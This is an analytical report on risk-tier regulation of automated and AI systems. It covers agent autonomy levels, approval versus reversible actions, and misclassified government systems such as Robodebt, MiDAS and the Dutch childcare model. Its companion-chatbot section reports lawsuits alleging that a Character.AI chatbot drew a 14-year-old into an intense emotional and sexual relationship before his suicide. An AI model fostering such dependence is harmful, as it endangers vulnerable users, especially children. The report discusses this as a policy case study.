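| L2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and the work |
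| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks about preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential steps |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. A certificate would need renewal if the agent got a new tool, such as access to a database.

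Like the driving levels, the agent levels don't measure risk. An L5 agent that sorts copies of holiday photos can do little harm, while an L2 agent can help its user wire money to the wrong account. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

In Anthropic's data, too, more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 on autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are rough, but a rule based on autonomy alone would be stricter about sending the reminders than about retrieving the records.

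*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and states that higher ones demand more rigorous controls. Other things being equal, that is reasonable, because a more autonomous agent gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes. But agents usually also differ in the stakes and reversibility of what they can do, so the level should be one factor alongside these.

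Newer proposals divide the work more finely. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds its five levels from four kinds of authority. A team using such a division could let an agent write code by itself but not release it. Li and colleagues propose spacing checks along a long task and always putting one before an irreversible action. This comes closer to a threshold for each action, but grading by stage can still be too coarse. A "payment" stage, for instance, would cover both a €3 bus ticket and the €400 flight.

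### Approval or a way to undo

A company can also make an action less harmful instead of asking someone to approve it. It can delay deletions, save messages as drafts, keep backups or give the agent a payment card with a low spending limit.

Suppose a company's agents delete 10,000 items a year, ten of them by mistake, and each mistake costs €20,000 if it is permanent. If staff had to approve every deletion and caught 13.6% of the mistakes, the same share as Anthropic's testers, the company would still lose about €173,000 a year. At 30 seconds per request, the reviews would take 83 hours. If the company instead delayed every deletion by 48 hours, and someone noticed nine of the ten mistakes in time and each of those cost €500 to put right, the loss would fall to €24,500. Even if people noticed only half the mistakes in time, it would be €102,500.

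Making an agent's actions reversible creates other problems. Backups keep data that the company may have promised to erase, and restoring an old version can destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file deleted edits that someone else had made since the agent's change. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

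Backups can't undo a disclosure, such as an email to a client, or a payment that nobody can recall, so approval is still useful for these actions. The company can make the requests easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in each request whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings if not. Users may also pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan instead of each step, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. They probably reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

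Sorting actions by reversibility won't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded tasks that involved no attacks, such as customer service jobs. The rules would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 if the agent had asked before every action that changed something. Saving earlier versions of files would have removed only one request, because few of the actions were suitable file edits. Still, the rules would have produced fewer than two requests per task, which a user could reasonably be expected to read. A programming agent that asks about every command can produce dozens in an hour, and there the company has more to gain from separate test databases and delayed deletion.

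## Systems that were placed in the wrong tier

A tiering scheme protects people only if each system or action is placed in the right tier. A system is misclassified when its tier doesn't match the harm it can do. This can leave a dangerous system with hardly any checks, or burden a harmless one with checks it doesn't need.

### Five faults with different remedies

Suppose a benefits program wrongly stops hundreds of payments, and it turns out to have been in a low tier. Before anyone changes the rules, they need to know what went wrong:

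| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The office misapplied the rule | It described a program that scores claimants as a document sorter | Audit the office's classifications |
| The categories missed the harm | The rule covers only software that learns from data, and this program doesn't | Amend the categories |
| The tier was right but its duties were empty | An officer signed every refusal but had ten seconds for each | Test whether the duties work |
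| The use changed after classification | The office began to stop payments on the basis of scores it had collected for statistics | Classify again at every change of use |
| The tier was too high | A program that puts files in date order needed an outside assessment | Lower the tier or exempt the program |

The remedies aren't interchangeable. Auditors who apply faulty categories will confirm the wrong tier, and moving a program up a tier achieves little if the higher tier also imposes no real duties.

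Outsiders can find it hard to tell which fault occurred. The US agencies that relabelled systems just before a deadline may have misapplied the rule or corrected a tier that was too high. A system's use can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as when drivers stop watching the road in a Level 2 car.

The best-known failures of automated government began before tiering rules existed, so they don't show that anyone misapplied one. Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits model date from 2013, and Australia's Robodebt from 2015. Canada's directive took effect in 2019, the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the current US memorandum is from 2025. These rules can be tested by applying them to the three earlier systems.

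### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to reclaim welfare payments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The department then issued debts to people who couldn't explain the difference.

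Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$100, so she appears to owe A$6,500. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income, which many people on benefits don't have.

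According to the court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. These figures don't measure how many debts were for the wrong amount, since some people did owe money. But the government has admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

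In late 2014, government lawyers advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging repeatedly, but the department kept using it.

The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. A Royal Commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million. Many can either take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their claim assessed individually. The court expects the last assessed claims to be paid by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation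 payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law to stop the payments from counting as income. Without it, the payments could reduce victims' benefits. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that helped fund the litigation has gone to the appeals court over its share.

The government expected the wider package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the main part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but Robodebt has cost it more than A$2.4 billion. The worst harm was that some people died by suicide, which no refund can repair. The settlement includes a category for people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

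### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. If an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS treated anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days as having lied on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers also counted as fraud, even if the claimant indicated the mistake was unintentional. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

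The most quoted error rate is 93%. It comes from an early review in which, according to the Associated Press (2017), the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated fraud findings. The full review covered 49,910 people and gave a lower figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results for people who hadn't appealed:

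| Who decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than fraud, because fraud depends on intent, which the system had no way to assess.

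The investigators' 44% reversal rate is poor too. Staff could use the same decision rules as the software, so their review often repeated the software's. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72% of the reversals by then in cases with staff involvement to the agency's averaging of wages over a whole quarter, which is essentially the same mistake as Robodebt's.

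The review ended in August 2017, two years after the agency switched off automatic decisions, and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. A court approved a further $20 million in January 2024, but only about 3,200 people share it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that a ruling had limited the case to claimants from whom the state had collected money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks.

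### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model learned from past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff saw a high score but no reasons for it.

Most of the harm came in the next step, when staff who found a small error or a missing receipt often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who couldn't prove a €200 payment might owe €10,000. The highest administrative court ended this all-or-nothing practice in October 2019, about six years after the model came into use.

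By 2025, the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. That number is a poor measure of the model's error rate, because many victims came to the tax administration's attention without a risk score. The administration also investigated whole groups of families who used the same childcare agency.

### The tiers they would get today

The table treats each system as new and as belonging to a body that the rules cover, but the US memorandum doesn't bind states such as Michigan.

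| System | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Probably not AI, so no tier | Covered; Level II or III, depending on the answers | Not AI, so no tier |
| MiDAS | Unclear whether it is AI; high-risk if so | Covered; Level II or III, depending on the answers | Not AI, so no tier |
| Dutch risk model | High-risk | Covered; level depends on the answers | High-impact if its score is a principal basis for decisions |

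Robodebt was probably too simple to fall under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude fixed rules and simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. Robodebt estimated a fortnight's income from a yearly average, which is much the same kind of calculation. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also says Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

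MiDAS is harder to classify under the guidelines. It ran on what its users called logic trees, which the agency had written. The guidelines exclude systems based on fixed rules but include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded. A tree that leads from a missed deadline to a finding of fraud could fit either description. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, so they don't settle such cases.

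The guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities from data, but ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers the method when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for benefits.

If ICCL is right, a department that replaced averaging with a model trained to estimate each fortnight's income would move from no tier to the high-risk one under the definition, even though it would probably make fewer mistakes. The department could avoid the duties by keeping the cruder method.

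Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, whether or not the software is AI, so a European version of Robodebt would have needed a legal basis and safeguards.

Canada's directive avoids most of this problem by focusing on a system's effects on people. It excludes pure calculations, and a department might argue that averaging income is one. But averaging assumes that a person's income was steady, which is a judgement, so the directive should cover it. The drawback of a broad definition is that departments also have to assess many harmless programs.

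### Whether the duties would have stopped the harm

In Michigan, a small accuracy test would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 85% of the fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of five cases, which an official could have checked in a day, would have had a 97% chance of including at least three wrong ones. All three sets of rules require some testing for systems in the relevant tiers, so MiDAS is the case where a higher tier is most likely to have helped.

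Requiring a person to approve each case would have helped less. A consultancy that advised the agency recommended review by an examiner, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system. That rule would have made it easier to follow the system than to correct it.

Human review of Robodebt's decisions would have been affordable. Two hours of an officer's time on each of the 794,000 debts, at A$60 an hour, would have cost about A$95 million, a small fraction of the money claimed. In practice, there was little review of any kind. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online phase calculated and notified debts. Compliance officers used to investigate such mismatches, so Robodebt also changed how the data matches were used. Using a match to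 create a debt belongs in a higher tier than using it to give an officer a lead, which might belong in a low one.

The department probably would not have classified Robodebt honestly, though. Its officials already had legal advice against the scheme, and Cabinet received a misleading description of it. Under self-classification, the same people could have answered that the average debt was moderate and that a refund would reverse it. On the Canadian scoring system, those answers might have put the scheme in Level II, where software may decide alone.

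Publication and outside checks would have been harder to get around. Carney notes that even experienced lawyers who took the scheme to court couldn't find out exactly how it worked. They would have learned this from a published assessment that mentioned averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

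The EU's AI Act would put the Dutch model in the right tier, and the duties that follow would have dealt with part of the problem. Testing for bias should have exposed the effect of citizenship, and officers who knew the reasons for a score could have questioned it. But the Act has no rule against reclaiming €10,000 over a €200 mistake, so even with a perfectly fair model parents would still have been treated this way, though the treatment would have been spread more evenly among Dutch and foreign parents.

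### Small errors in a low tier

Carney goes further, concluding from Australia's experience that risk tiers have no place in welfare. The main example is a fault in how government computers split earnings between two payment fortnights, which caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Each fortnightly error was small, so an assessor could easily have rated the calculation low-risk, but the errors built up for years. An error of A$8 a fortnight comes to more than A$2,000 in ten years.

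Counting the number of decisions as part of the stakes would meet this objection, though an assessor in a hurry may not do so.

Carney's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the officials who decide what counts as a serious loss are usually better off than the people who bear it. Any debt can frighten someone on the edge of poverty, and an accusation of cheating may hurt more than the debt itself. Claimants could help set the error costs, but Carney doubts governments would really listen to them.

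Carney would rather regulate harms, including lost time and loss of control over one's affairs, than risks. That would give a regulator a better list of what to look for. But a regulator with 20 inspectors and 2,000 systems would still have to decide which to inspect first, and that order would work much like a set of tiers.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The EU AI Act currently places them in a tier where the main specific duty is to make clear that the user is talking to a machine.

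Lawsuits in the United States suggest that the tier does not account for a serious harm. In one, filed in Florida in October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship before he died by suicide. She claimed that the company had designed the product to keep children attached to it and had failed to protect them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and some similar ones brought by other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

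If the allegations are true, a transparency duty would not have helped much. Character.AI already told users that its characters weren't real, and people can become dependent on a character even when they know that.

The lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. Even if it affected only one user in a million, a service with 20 million users would harm 20 people, some of them permanently. Other users may benefit from the companionship, so putting every companion chatbot in the strictest tier could also do harm. A separate threshold for children would fit the evidence better. Character.AI moved in that direction in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

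A low tier doesn't mean that no law applies:

- The AI Act bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm, though this could be hard to prove.
- Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, another companion app, €5 million in 2025, partly because it lacked effective age checks.
- New EU liability rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. They apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.
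- California has required companion services since January 2026 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it compensates people only after the harm, and only if the company can pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits came before the bankruptcy, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

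Another problem with general chatbots is that people's use of them can change. A teenager may start by asking an assistant for help with homework and end up confiding in it every night, but the tier and the provider's description of the product stay the same.

### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images. The original AI Act didn't specifically ban them. Its main relevant requirement was to label deepfakes, which is almost useless here because a label doesn't undo the humiliation of a pupil whose classmates are sharing the picture.

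Lawmakers moved the apps to the prohibited tier in July 2026, and the ban took effect in December. DeepNude, an early app of this kind, appeared in 2019, five years before the Act became law, so the original omission was a gap in the categories rather than a failure to foresee the technology.

Most of the tools for setting a deployment threshold don't work for these apps. A lower error rate makes them more harmful because the pictures are more convincing. The victim isn't the user and has no chance to object beforehand, and nobody can withdraw an image once people have copied it. Because the use itself has so little value, a ban makes more sense than a list of conditions.

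The ban still needs a boundary, because many general image models can produce such pictures if their safeguards fail, and banning all of them would also stop people from using them to make advertisements or retouch family photos. The ban works best against apps made to produce these pictures, so criminal law has to deal with people who misuse other tools or share the results.

### Tiers that are too high

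Meeting the requirements of a high tier can cost more than the harm they prevent. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. These forecasts were based on an early draft of the Act, so actual costs may differ.

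Suppose a tool screens applicants for short holiday jobs. It handles 2,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them. Those 40 people soon find similar work, so they lose an average of €20 each, or €800 a year in total. If compliance cost €10,000 and prevented half the errors, it would take 25 years to pay for itself. If each error cost the applicant €2,000 instead, compliance would pay for itself in three months.

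Small companies are at a disadvantage because some costs are fixed. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. With 1,000 customers, that is at most €330 per customer, but with ten it is at least €19,300. Uncertainty about classification adds to the cost, because a cautious company may treat every unclear system as high-risk. In appliedAI's early test, 40% of systems were hard to classify.

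When a system is placed in too strict a tier, the delay can do more harm than the extra paperwork. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a region that screens 100,000 women a year waited a year for a similar system, it would find about 140 fewer cancers. That delay would do real harm, but 140 is not a count of lives lost, because some of those tumours would never have caused trouble and doctors would find others later.

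A high tier may still be right for such a system, since a program that missed tumours could kill people. The regulator has to judge whether each month of assessment is likely to reveal a problem that justifies the delay. A local trial with double-checking might settle this faster than a long review of documents.

Michigan's experience suggests a similar risk of overcorrecting after a scandal. State law now forbids fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Bridge Michigan's article on the settlement reports that the agency paid billions to actual fraudsters during the pandemic. An audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. The article doesn't show that the stricter law caused these losses, and the law still allows a computer to flag a case. But comparing claims with death records is cheap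 and fairly reliable, and a state that treated it like MiDAS would lose a useful check.

There is less evidence about systems placed in too high a tier than about those placed too low, partly because people harmed by an overly high tier can't tell that they were. Robodebt victims received letters stating a sum, but a woman whose tumour went undetected can't know that an unavailable program would have found it. Lawsuits and public inquiries therefore push regulators towards stricter tiers. To correct for this, a regulator could check a random sample of high-tier systems as well as low-tier ones and publish an estimate of the harm each delay causes.
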